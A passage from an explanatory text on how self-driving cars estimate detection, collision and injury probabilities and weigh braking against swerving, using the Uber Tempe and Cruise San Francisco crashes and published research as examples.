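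If the detector draws two boxes around a single person 20% of the time instead of 10%, perhaps because it is dark, the probability that there are two people falls to 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.14) ≈ 0.63. The boxes on the screen are the same in both cases, but the lower probability can be enough to change which action a rule selects. If the software passed on only the most likely count, it would report two people both times.

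There may be a second person even if the detector shows just one box. With the original error rates, the detector shows one box in 60 of the situations with two people and 630 of those with one, so the probability of two people is 60 ÷ 690, or about 9%.

The detector's recall for pairs is 80%, and the precision of its "two people" result is 0.77. If pairs become rarer, recall stays the same but precision falls. On a quiet road where only 10% of these situations involve two people, the probability that two boxes correspond to two people would be 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.09) ≈ 0.47. A developer who measured precision in a busy city centre would overestimate it for the quiet road.

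The next frame raises the probability from 0.77 to 0.96 if it also shows two boxes and its errors are unrelated to those of the first. But if the second box comes from a reflection beside a single person, the reflection will probably still be there a tenth of a second later. The next frame then adds almost no information, and software that treats the frames as independent will greatly overestimate the probability.

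### Tempe, 2018

The calculation above assumes that the software has at least recognized that people are present. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with a lidar on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras. The road was dry and had street lighting, and a human operator sat in the driver's seat.

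The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had recorded. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 71 km/h. The software kept detecting her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian:

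| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's path |
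| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The changes in classification were so harmful because, after each one, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but after each change the software treated her as a new object with no known movement. If the classification lasted long enough, the software assumed that she was travelling along the next lane, as a vehicle or bicycle there normally would. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

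The car would have had enough room to stop if it had predicted her path early. It was about 74 metres from the point of collision 3.9 seconds before impact. The software limited its own braking to 7 metres per second squared and built up to this gradually, but by a rough calculation the car would still have needed only about 42 metres to stop.

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. During the delay, the software was supposed to verify the hazard while the operator took over. This is the same threshold trade-off, because the delay reduced unnecessary braking but also made the car brake later for real people. When the delay ended, the software still could not avoid the collision within its braking limit, so it sounded an alert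 and planned only a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at about 63 km/h just before it hit her.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. Uber kept the Volvo's own emergency braking off while Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 16 km/h in the other three. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's tracking history after reclassifying it, and to brake as hard as its limit allowed even when braking could not prevent a crash.

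### San Francisco, 2023

A driverless Cruise car made a different mistake in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver in the next lane hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her too. The car stopped, then dragged her about 6 metres while trying to pull over with her trapped underneath.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) assembles a timeline from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The Cruise car had tracked the woman for more than half a minute, and one of its cameras recorded the other driver hitting her. The car lost track of her 2 seconds before its own impact and then detected her only intermittently. It last correctly classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact. It still braked, because it detected something in the space ahead and treated it as a possible vulnerable road user. In this it did better than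 the Uber car, which could treat an unknown object beside its path as stationary and ignore it.

The car's own body then blocked much of the lidar's view of the woman, and the collision software wrongly classified the impact as coming from the side. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator, explains that the car's response depended on where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. Because of the wrong classification, it pulled over, dragging the woman. A map error also contributed, as the map didn't show that the car was already in the outermost lane.

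The car began to move again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, before any remote operator could look at the situation. A camera on its left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. The car eventually stopped because a wheel was slipping against her body, which the software treated as a problem with the car's movement.

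Cruise and Koopman disagree about whether the car could have avoided the first impact. In a blog post about the investigation, Cruise wrote that the car "unavoidably struck her". Koopman cites the technical report's finding that braking as soon as she entered the lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, would have avoided contact. He also notes that the car had slowed by only about 1 km/h when it hit her, whereas the recall report describes aggressive braking. The timings support Koopman on both points, though a car can brake that early only if it has already predicted that the person beside it may end up in its lane.

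Cruise recalled the collision software on all 950 of its driverless systems and said the car would have stayed where it was with the update. It estimated that the old software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

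## Estimating the chance of a collision

The Cruise car's chance of avoiding its first impact depended on how early it braked and how quickly it could slow down. The same factors limit the ego vehicle in the worked example. Before it can compare braking in its lane with swerving towards the roadside, it has to estimate how fast it would be going when it reached the people there and whether they would still be in its way.

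### Braking and swerving share the same grip

The car is travelling at 15 m/s, and the one or two people in its lane are 16.5 metres ahead. Suppose that it takes 0.3 seconds to react and can then brake at 7.5 m/s², which means losing 7.5 m/s of speed every second. It covers 4.5 metres during the delay and has 12 metres left for braking. Its speed when it reaches the people is:

impact speed = √(v² − 2a(d − vt))

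Here v is the initial speed, a the deceleration, d the distance available and t the delay before braking. The impact speed is √(225 − 2 × 7.5 × 12) = √45 ≈ 6.7 m/s, or 24 km/h. The car would need 19.5 metres to stop, only 3 metres more than it has.

Swerving depends on the same tyres as braking, and the two share one limit:

braking² + sideways acceleration² ≤ grip²

Grip is the greatest acceleration the tyres can produce in any direction, here 7.5 m/s². Engineers draw this limit as a circle, called Kamm's circle. As *Can Physics Teaching be improved by Explanation of Tricks with a Motorcycle?* (2010) explains, a vehicle that exceeds this limit slides off in a straight line, and its locked wheels slow it about 15% less than rolling wheels would.

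If the car spends 6 m/s² on swerving, it has √(7.5² − 6²) = 4.5 m/s² left for braking. If the person at the roadside is also 16.5 metres ahead, the car reaches her at √(225 − 2 × 4.5 × 12) = √117 ≈ 10.8 m/s, or 39 km/h. By then it has moved about 2.6 metres sideways, enough to miss the people in the lane. But if it hits her, it does so about 60% faster than it would have hit them by braking without swerving, which affects how badly she is hurt.

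Swerving works much better when there is free space to swerve into. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) reports 1,880 simulations of emergencies at a T-junction, with varying car speed, time to collision and road friction. Steering strategies avoided the collision in 81% of cases. The average remaining impact speed was 9.0 km/h with steering and 18.9 km/h with emergency braking alone.

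The car also has to decide when to start steering away. *Functional Architecture and Implementation of an Autonomous Emergency Steering System* (Van der Ploeg, Wouters and colleagues, 2022) describes software that estimates what the vehicle can do, plans several paths within those limits, and checks each path's feasibility and risk. The software starts to steer based on a "time to evade", and it can replan the path if the measurements change.

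### Errors in distance, delay and friction

The calculated impact speed is only as accurate as the numbers in the formula. If the people are actually 18 metres away instead of 16.5, the car reaches them at 4.7 m/s, and if they are 15 metres away, at 8.2 m/s. An error of 1.5 metres, or 9% of the distance, changes the impact speed by 22–30%.

Errors matter this much because each metre of braking reduces the square of the car's speed by the same amount. The car loses only 1.6 m/s in the first 3 metres of braking, but 2.8 m/s in the last 3. A small error therefore makes a large difference to the speed of a car that has nearly stopped.

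A slower reaction has the same effect as a shorter distance. An extra 0.1 seconds raises the impact speed from 6.7 to 8.2 m/s. If the car waited an extra 0.2 seconds for its tracker to confirm a detection, the impact speed would be 9.5 m/s.

A car also has to estimate its grip on the road. Braking at 7.5 m/s² requires a friction coefficient of about 0.76, which is realistic on a dry road but not on ice. In one scenario in *Traction Adaptive Motion Planning at the Limits of Handling* (2020), a pedestrian enters the lane 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 8 m/s, just as the friction coefficient drops from 0.8 to 0.2. By a rough calculation, the car could stop in about 4 metres at 0.8 but would need about 16 metres at 0.2. The paper compares a planner that assumes 0.8 throughout with one that adapts to the current friction. The adaptive planner is given the true friction in this scenario,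 whereas a real car would have to estimate it.

With a friction coefficient of 0.2, the car in the worked example would reach the people in its lane at 13.3 m/s. Even if it used all its grip for steering, it would move only about 0.6 metres sideways before reaching them. Software that assumed a dry road would still list the swerve as an option, and the decision rule might select a trajectory the car could not follow.

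### Predicting where people will be

The car would reach the people in its lane in about 1.4 seconds, or the roadside in 1.2 seconds. Someone walking at an ordinary pace covers nearly 2 metres in that time, enough to step out of the car's path or into it. The software therefore uses the positions it has already tracked to predict where each person will be.

In *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026) used recordings of pedestrians to test several neural networks that predict where people will walk. Each network receives a person's positions over 3.2 seconds and predicts their positions over the next 4.8 seconds. Some also use the movements of people nearby. For each future moment, the network returns a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean position and a spread around it.

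The output is a spread because a person's earlier steps don't show whether she is about to stop, and the measurements of those steps contain errors. The standard deviation measures the size of the spread. In one dimension, about 68% of a normal distribution lies within one standard deviation of the mean.

The spread grows with time because an error in someone's speed moves her predicted position further off every second. If the errors in position and speed are unrelated:

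spread² = (position error)² + (speed error × time)²

For the people in the lane, suppose the standard deviation is 0.3 metres for their sideways position and 0.3 m/s for their sideways speed. After 1.4 seconds, the spread in their position is √(0.3² + 0.42²) ≈ 0.5 metres. The person at the roadside is harder to predict because she might stand still, step back or start to cross. If her speed has a standard deviation of 0.8 m/s, the spread in her position after 1.2 seconds is √(0.3² + 0.96²) ≈ 1.0 metre.

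In Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues' tests, a network called Social-LSTM predicted where pedestrians would be over the next 4.8 seconds. Its error averaged 0.95 metres over that period and 1.67 metres at the end of it. The best result in any scene was 0.23 metres on average and 0.44 metres at the end. Predictions for a car about to crash cover a shorter time, which should reduce the error, but people in its path may behave less predictably than people strolling through a crowd.

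A network's estimate of its own uncertainty can also be wrong. In one scene, the regions that should have contained 99% of the true positions contained only about 82%. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues attribute such errors partly to the usual training method, which scores a prediction by how much probability it assigned to the true position. Training can often improve this score more easily by moving the predicted mean closer to the true position than by making the predicted spread realistic. Their alternative also checks whether regions of every size contain the right share of true positions.

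A realistic spread can matter more than an accurate mean, though it doesn't seem to help in every setting. When they retrained one network with their method on a small dataset, its average error rose from 1.14 to 3.25 metres. Yet a simulated robot that used the network's predictions to cross the crowd collided in 9% of scenarios instead of 20%, though it took longer detours and needed about twice as much time. There were 44 scenarios, so this means about four collisions instead of nine. In another scene, the retraining slightly increased the collision rate for three of the four networks.

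### Calculating the probability

The car and a person collide if they overlap when the car reaches her. If the car is 1.8 metres wide and the person 0.5, they touch when their centres are less than 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15 metres apart, measured across the road. This distance is their combined half-width. Assume that the car follows its planned trajectory exactly and that the person's sideways position has a normal distribution. If m is the mean offset of the person from the centre of the car's path and s is the standard deviation:

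collision probability = Φ((1.15 − m) ÷ s) − Φ((−1.15 − m) ÷ s)

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean, and any spreadsheet can calculate it. The formula subtracts the probability of a position below the danger zone's lower edge from the probability of a position below its upper edge, which leaves the probability of a position inside the zone.

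If a person in the lane has a mean offset of 0.5 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the collision probability is Φ(1.3) − Φ(−3.3) ≈ 0.903 − 0.0005 ≈ 0.90. If the person at the roadside has a mean offset of 0.85 metres from the swerving car's path with a standard deviation of 1.0 metres, the probability is Φ(0.3) − Φ(−2.0) ≈ 0.618 − 0.023 ≈ 0.60.

If two people are in the lane, we give each a 0.90 probability of being hit. Because they are close together, the car will probably hit both or neither. This doesn't affect expected harm, because the two risks add up to the same total whether or not the outcomes are linked.

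Software that predicted only the most likely position would treat both collisions as certain, since both mean offsets are below 1.15 metres. It would also treat someone with a mean offset of 1.3 metres as safe, although with a standard deviation of 1.0 metre the car would have a 43% chance of hitting them.

The next table shows how the probability changes with the spread.

| Mean offset | Standard deviation 0.5 m | 1.0 m | 2.0 m |
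|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| 0.85 m | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2.0 m | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

When a car is less certain where someone will be, it calculates a higher chance of hitting them if they are expected to be outside its path, as one would hope, but a lower chance if they are expected to be in it. A car with a dirty camera could therefore calculate a lower chance of hitting a person straight ahead than a car with a clean camera would.

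This can distort a comparison between two options. In the worked example, the swerve looks safer partly because the car can't predict the position of the person at the roadside as precisely as those of the people in the lane. If it could, her collision probability would be 0.73 instead of 0.60. Among people expected to be in its path, a car that minimises expected harm will tend to steer towards those whose movements it can predict least, and these may well include children.

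### Speed and accuracy

The formula above uses only the sideways position at one moment. To estimate the chance that two vehicles will collide, the software also needs their lengths and headings, because a car standing across the lane blocks more of it. *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2025) defines the collision probability as the total probability of all positions and headings at which the two vehicles would overlap. This is slow to calculate exactly for rectangular vehicles.

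A common solution is Monte Carlo sampling. The software draws thousands of random positions and headings from the predicted distribution and counts how many lead to an overlap. The estimate varies between runs. If the true probability is 0.60, an estimate from 1,000 samples will usually fall between 0.57 and 0.63.

Even small variations in the estimates can disrupt a planner that may only use trajectories below a fixed collision probability. Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated the same overtaking manoeuvre eight times with 1,000 samples per estimate. The car took a different path each time, and in four runs the planner eventually could not find a permitted trajectory.

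Their own method covers each vehicle with a row of overlapping circles, because overlap between circles is easier to calculate than overlap between rectangles. The circles extend beyond the bodywork, so the method can overestimate the collision probability but never underestimate it, apart from small numerical errors. For a car 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide, a single circle would extend almost 1.5 metres beyond each side, while three circles would extend only 0.25 metres. In their simulations, using three circles instead of two changed the estimate by up to about 10 percentage points when an oncoming car passed, but adding a fourth made little difference. Monte Carlo sampling with 10,000 samples took about 23 times as long as the circle method.

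A pedestrian is simpler to model because one circle fits a person fairly well and heading hardly matters. The earlier version of the method, in *Fast Collision Probability Estimation for Automated Driving using Multi-circular Shape Approximations* (2024), might therefore be enough for the worked example, although it did not yet cover collisions between two vehicles that are each modeled as several circles.

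*Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to calculate risk by assigning a severity to each pair of circles that might touch. With three circles per vehicle, a laptop needed an average of 0.42 milliseconds for the collision probability and 0.43 for the risk, so including severity adds almost no time. Both calculations required about 6.5 seconds of preparation, which could be done in advance. The paper relied on the 2025 results for the accuracy of the probabilities and did not test it again.

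Kern and Birkner (2026), in *MoCCA*, tried to make the calculation faster still. Their method uses only one circle per vehicle and moves it to the point where the two vehicles are closest. They compared it with three alternatives:

| Method | Average time | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, 10,000 samples | 13.5 ms | Too high or too low |
| Several circles | 0.60 ms | Too high |
| One movable circle | 0.045 ms | Too high or too low |
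| One large circle | 0.038 ms | Too high |

These differences matter because a planner needs many estimates. Checking 20 trajectories at 10 moments each against 5 people requires 1,000 estimates. With several circles, running them one after another would take 0.6 seconds, during which the car travels 9 metres. With one movable circle, it would take 0.045 seconds, or 0.7 metres of travel. A car could run many estimates in parallel, however, and Kern and Birkner do not say how fast the calculation has to be.

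The movable circle is less reliable. When two cars passed each other 1.1 metres apart and their headings were almost certain, it gave a collision probability of about 33%, whereas Monte Carlo sampling gave 2%. When the headings were very uncertain, it could miss collisions caused by one car turning, and this error was at most 49.6%.

Kern and Birkner propose an extra safety distance that reduces the bound to 0.3%. By their formula, this distance is about 15 centimetres if the heading's standard deviation is 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees). At the 0.5 radians used in their main tests, it would be about 41 metres, which is far too much for a road.

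In all of these simulations, the researchers supplied the spread. The results show how well the software calculates a probability from a given distribution, but not whether the distribution is right. A wrong distribution may be the larger problem for the people in the worked example. If the software uses a standard deviation of 0.5 metres when the correct value is 1.0, it calculates 0.90 for a person in the lane instead of 0.69, and improving the calculation will not correct this error.

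### What a normal distribution leaves out

A normal distribution has one peak, but a person often chooses between distinct actions. Suppose the person at the roadside is equally likely to stay where she is, almost straight ahead of the swerving car, or to step 2 metres back out of its path. The mean lies halfway between these positions, where she will almost certainly not be. If the mean offset is 0.85 metres and the standard deviation about 1.0, the formula gives 0.60 as before, but the true collision probability is 0.50. If she is instead 80% likely to stay and 20% likely to jump back further, the mean and standard deviation can be the same while the true probability is 0.80.

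Tolksdorf and colleagues suggest calculating a separate collision probability for each behaviour, multiplying it by the likelihood of that behaviour, and adding the results. For a person equally likely to stay or step back, this gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.50, which is correct. The software still needs the likelihoods, which are hard to estimate for a sudden turn because little in the person's earlier movement points to it.

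The calculation omits people hidden from view. Tolksdorf and colleagues mention blocked views as a source of uncertainty, but their method starts with a road user whose position the car has already estimated. A developer could add a hypothetical person behind each obstacle. If there were a 5% chance that somebody would step out from behind a parked van, and a 60% chance of hitting anyone who did, the car would use a collision probability of 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. The 5% would have to come from data on how often people step out in such places.

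Finally, the methods above ignore how people react to the car. They predict where everyone will be and then test each of the car's possible trajectories against that same prediction. Many simulations also leave out these reactions. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) tested a planner that divides risk among road users, but the other vehicles kept to their paths whatever the car did. The pedestrians around Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues' robot came from recordings, so they could not step aside for it.

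To include people's reactions, the software would need a separate prediction for each trajectory the car might take. Those reactions could raise or lower the estimated risk of either option. The person at the roadside may see the car turning towards her and jump back, although she would have only 1.2 seconds. The people in the lane may run for the roadside just as the car swerves there, so swerving would endanger up to three people instead of one.

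## Estimating how badly each person would be hurt

On the estimates so far, the ego vehicle would hit the people in its lane at 24 km/h if it braked, or the person at the roadside at 39 km/h if it swerved. The faster collision is worse, but a rule that adds up risks requires an estimate of how much worse. The usual way to get one is to look at what happened to other people hit at similar speeds.

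### Grading an injury

Medical professionals grade crash injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS). According to the European Commission, it ranks each injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (untreatable). A score of 3 means a serious injury, such as a broken thigh bone. A person's overall grade is their highest score, called the Maximum AIS or MAIS, so MAIS3+ means at least one injury that is serious or worse. The European Commission and its road safety group adopted MAIS3+ as their definition of a serious injury in January 2013, according to *Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS)*, a page by AAAM, the association that publishes the scale.

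AIS scores only rank injuries by severity. An injury graded 4 is worse than one graded 2, but not twice as bad, so a car cannot add up the scores across people. Researchers instead choose a cut-off, usually MAIS3+, and estimate the probability that each person's injuries reach it, because these probabilities can be added.

### From crash records to a curve

Each crash record supplies a speed and an outcome, either seriously injured or not. Logistic regression turns a pile of such records into a smooth curve by assuming that:

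ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × speed

Here p is the probability of serious injury, and p ÷ (1 − p) is the odds. The number a fixes the risk at very low speeds, and b sets how quickly the odds grow as speed rises. The software searches for the a and b that make the recorded outcomes most probable. The curve of p against speed is S-shaped, flat at first, steep in the middle and flat again near 1.

Tefft (2011), in *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death*, a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, fitted curves relating impact speed to injury risk using data on 422 pedestrians hit in six US cities between 1994 and 1998. The sample included too many severe crashes, with 15.6% of the pedestrians dying compared with 8.3% nationally, so Tefft gave each death less weight and each mild case more. This weighting raised the estimated speed at which 10% of pedestrians suffer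 severe injury from 13 to 16 mph. Impact speed was missing from 67 of the records, so Tefft estimated it statistically.

*A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) is based on 202 crashes, mostly from Michigan. *Safe speeds* (Lübbe, Wu and Jeppsson, 2022) is based on German records. The table gives the speeds at which the risk reaches 10%.

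| Study | Crashes | Injury counted | 10% injured | 10% killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tefft | US, 1994–1998 | AIS 4+ or death | 26 km/h | 37 km/h |
| Monfort and Mueller | US, 2015–2022 | MAIS3+ or death | 24 km/h | 50 km/h |
| Lübbe and colleagues | Germany, 1999–2020 | MAIS3+ | 29 km/h | 56 km/h |

The figures in the injury column are less consistent than they look, because Tefft counted only injuries of grade 4 and above. The speeds at which the risk of death reaches 10% differ by 13 km/h between the two American studies, but in both the risk reaches 50% at about 68 km/h.

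Monfort and Mueller think their results differ from the German ones largely because of the shape of American vehicles. At the average impact speed in their sample, a pedestrian hit by a typical passenger car had a 29% chance of serious injury or death. For a typical pickup truck, whose hood is 33 centimetres higher, the chance was 60%. When they set the hood height to that of the typical car, their curve roughly matched the German one.

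The S-shape is also partly a modelling choice. Tefft tried more flexible curves and found no significant improvement, but *Pedestrian fatality and impact speed squared* (2018) fitted French data better by using the square of the speed and a different function. For people inside cars, Lübbe, Jeppsson and colleagues found that constructing the curve differently doubled, to 140 km/h, the speed at which the risk of serious injury reached 10% in crashes on the occupant's own side.

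### The harm equations

A planner has to estimate harm for cars, trucks and cyclists as well as pedestrians, and for collisions at any angle. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, did this with two equations. The first estimates how abruptly the collision changes the speed of party A when it meets party B:

Δv_A = m_B ÷ (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A v_B cos α)

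The second converts this change into harm:

H = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The symbols are:

- m_A and m_B, the masses of the two parties
- v_A and v_B, their speeds just before the collision
- α, the angle between their directions of travel
- Δv, the change of speed from the first equation
- c₀, which sets the harm at very low speeds
- c₁, which sets how quickly harm rises with Δv
- c_area, an adjustment for the part of the vehicle that takes the impact

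The square root is the speed at which the two parties close in on each other. If they move off together after the impact, then by conservation of momentum each party's velocity changes by a share of the closing speed, and the lighter one gets the larger share. If two equally heavy cars, each travelling at 15 m/s, meet head-on, their closing speed is 30 m/s and each car's velocity changes by 15 m/s. If they meet at a right angle, the change is 10.6 m/s. The European Commission notes that a heavy goods vehicle can have 20 times the mass of a car. If the two met head-on at 15 m/s each, the car's velocity would change by 28.6 m/s and the truck's by 1.4 m/s.

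Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the second equation to US crash records, once for people protected by a vehicle and once for pedestrians, cyclists and others without that protection. H is the fitted probability of MAIS3+, so multiplying it by the collision probability gives the chance of being hit and seriously injured. The two groups need separate curves because their risks differ. In Lübbe and colleagues' data, the chance of serious injury reached 10% at a closing speed of 29 km/h for pedestrians and 112 km/h for car drivers.

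The records were also biased by who was in the car. Every moving car has a driver but many have no front passenger, so impacts on the driver's side injure more people. A planner using the raw figures would have treated the passenger's side as the better side to hit, even when someone was sitting there. Geisslinger and colleagues removed this bias by giving both sides the same value of c_area.

In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) later used the model's equations to train a simulated car, and assumed that a reliable perception system would supply the inputs.

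### Harm in the worked example

When a car hits a pedestrian, the first equation hardly matters. If the car weighs 1,500 kilograms and a standing pedestrian 75, her speed changes by 95% of the impact speed and the car's by 5%. The example therefore uses the impact speed v, in metres per second, in place of Δv:

H = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(4.0 − 0.267v))

The coefficients 4.0 and 0.267 are invented. They give the following harm values:

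- person in the lane, hit at 6.7 m/s: H ≈ 0.10
- person at the roadside, hit at 10.8 m/s: H ≈ 0.25

Monfort and Mueller give a formula that can be used to check these numbers. For an average pedestrian and an average vehicle in their sample, it gives about 10% at the lower speed and 31% at the higher one. With the hood height of a typical passenger car, it gives about 10% and 24%. So the invented curve is realistic for an ordinary car but too low for an SUV or a pickup.

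The published curve is also uncertain. In Monfort and Mueller's model, each extra km/h multiplies the odds of serious injury by about 1.10, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.07 to 1.13. The two collisions differ in speed by almost 15 km/h, and the factor compounds over that difference. If the risk in the lane is held at 10%, the risk at the roadside could be from about 24% to 41%.

Errors in the car's own measurements add to this. With the 1.5-metre distance error considered earlier, the harm in the lane would be 0.14 if the people were closer than measured, or 0.06 if they were further away.

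The invented curve also gives a harm of 0.02 at a speed of zero, because a logistic function never reaches 0. This error doesn't matter in a crash, but software that checks thousands of slow, gentle contacts should not treat such values as real harm.

### What the sensors leave out

Two people hit at the same speed can have very different injuries. Much of the difference comes from facts that a car's sensors rarely provide:

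- Age and frailty. Tefft found that a 70-year-old's risk of severe injury equals that of a 30-year-old hit 9.3 mph (15 km/h) faster, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 13.4 mph.
- Body position at impact. The crash study that Tefft used left out anyone sitting or lying in the road, so his curve does not cover the child who trips and falls in Millar's tunnel problem.
- Seat belts. A camera may show that another car has a driver, but seldom whether she is belted in.
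- What a thrown person lands on. Grass is kinder than a kerb, and tall vehicles tend to throw people forward, where the same vehicle may then run them over.

A car's software can at least store the exact height of the car's hood, and the manufacturer could fit a separate injury curve for each model.

Without the other facts, the car has to use the average risk. Tefft's published risks are averages. To get the risk at 25 mph, he used his model to calculate the risk each of the 422 pedestrians would have faced at that speed, given their age, build and the type of vehicle, and then took a weighted mean. That mean may not be close to the risk of any person in the group.

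The average curve can be far off for a particular person. At 39 km/h, the average risk of serious injury is 31%, but Monfort and Mueller's formula gives about 19% for a 20-year-old and 57% for an 80-year-old. Suppose the person in the lane is 80 and the person at the roadside is 20. Braking in lane would hit the 80-year-old at 24 km/h, with a 26% chance of serious injury, whereas swerving would hit the 20-year-old at 39 km/h, with a 19% chance. A car using the average curve would wrongly rate the slower collision as less harmful. These ages are extreme, and the effect of age is uncertain. For a 60-year age gap, Monfort and Mueller's confidence interval for the increase in the odds runs from a factor of 2 to a factor of 33.

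The average is still useful to a manufacturer with a large fleet because, over thousands of crashes, overestimates for robust people and underestimates for frail people partly cancel out in the total number of injuries. But it still underestimates the risk to a frail 80-year-old in any single crash.

Average injury risks are hardly available for children. Tefft excluded everyone under 15 because only five of the 126 in the records had died, too few to fit a curve. Monfort and Mueller excluded anyone aged 15 or younger because a hood that hits an adult's hip may hit a child's chest or head. A car's estimate for a child based on either curve would therefore be a guess. Detectors also miss children more often than other pedestrians.

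### Death and lifelong injury

The harm scale used so far runs from no injury at 0 to death at 1. In Geisslinger and colleagues' model, 1 means that a serious injury is certain, whether or not it is fatal. They chose this definition to avoid deciding in general whether death is worse than an injury that limits someone for life. They also left out age, gender and quality of life.

This avoids having to decide how much worse death is than a serious injury, but the model still treats them as equally bad. H is 1 whether a collision is sure to break a thigh bone or sure to kill, and few people would be indifferent between the two. A more careful designer might want a category for life-changing injuries, between the broken bone and death, but Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025) points out that these have no common definition, which is why most studies use MAIS3+ instead.

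The choice of injury cut-off changes the comparison in the worked example. By Monfort and Mueller's formula for an average pedestrian and vehicle, the roadside collision is about three times as likely as the in-lane collision to cause a serious or fatal injury, and about six times as likely to kill (2.3% against 0.4%). Using the same crash data, a designer who counted only deaths would therefore rate swerving about twice as bad, relative to braking in lane, as a designer who counted all serious and fatal injuries.

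Engineers have a good reason to prefer the broad category, MAIS3+, though it has nothing to do with how bad death is. The risk of a MAIS3+ injury can be estimated more reliably than the risk of death. Deaths are rare at these speeds, so a curve based on them alone would rest on very few cases, and an error of half a percentage point could more than double a risk of 0.4%.

### The helmet problem

Suppose a car cannot avoid hitting one of two cyclists. It would hit either at the same speed, but only one is wearing a helmet. Lübbe and colleagues note that protective equipment partly explains why injury risks differ between road users, so an accurate harm model would give the helmeted cyclist a lower H. A car that minimises expected harm would steer towards her. So would a car that follows maximin, because she has the better chance of surviving.

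The objection is that the car would punish the cyclist with the helmet for being careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that being hit causes a harm of 0.4 without a helmet and 0.3 with one. If neither cyclist wore a helmet, the car would be equally likely to hit either, and each would face an expected harm of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. If one of them puts on a helmet, the car always hits her, and her expected harm rises to 0.30. The total falls from 0.40 to 0.30, but she now bears all of it. In this situation, a helmet would have to cut the harm by more than half to benefit its wearer.

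Someone who cares only about total harm can reply that such choices are very rare. If one collision in 1,000 involved a choice like this, a cyclist's helmet would still reduce her harm by 0.1 in each of the other 999, so she would be better off wearing it. This is a good answer to the worry that cyclists would stop wearing helmets, provided they reason this way and don't just hear that cars aim at helmets. It does not answer the complaint that the car treats her unfairly when it does face such a choice.

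A designer can also leave helmets out of the model. Geisslinger and colleagues' equations have no term for them, so the two cyclists get the same H and the car needs some other way to choose. Choosing at random would raise the average harm from 0.30 to 0.35, which seems a modest increase to accept so that the car doesn't hit a cyclist for wearing a helmet.

Steering towards a cyclist without a helmet instead of one wearing a helmet would reward caution, but the car would deliberately cause the worse injury. It would also mean assuming that the cyclist was careless, when somebody may have just stolen her helmet.

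Leaving out helmets does not solve the problem, because the equations still account for other protection. People inside vehicles have a lower H than cyclists at the same change of speed, and the first equation gives the occupants of a heavy car a smaller change of speed than those of a light one. A buyer who chose a heavy car to protect her family would become the preferred target, like the helmeted cyclist.

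A helmet protects its wearer without endangering anyone else, whereas the extra mass of a heavy car makes collisions worse for whoever it hits, which is a reason to treat the two differently. Geisslinger and colleagues argue along these lines that motorised road users have a special responsibility towards weaker ones, because their mass and speed create most of the danger in traffic. The argument is weaker for a car with better airbags or a stronger passenger cell, which protect occupants much as a helmet does. If a vehicle's harm model became accurate enough to include these features, the vehicle would steer towards the people who had paid for them.

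## Choosing an action when the estimates are uncertain

If the ego vehicle brakes in its lane, it has a 0.9 chance of hitting each person there, with a harm of 0.10, so each person's risk is 0.09. If it swerves, it has a 0.6 chance of hitting the person at the roadside, with a harm of 0.25, so her risk is 0.15. The vehicle doesn't know whether one or two people are in the lane. Braking is better if there is one (0.09 against 0.15), and swerving is better if there are two (0.18 against 0.15).

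### Two-thirds sure

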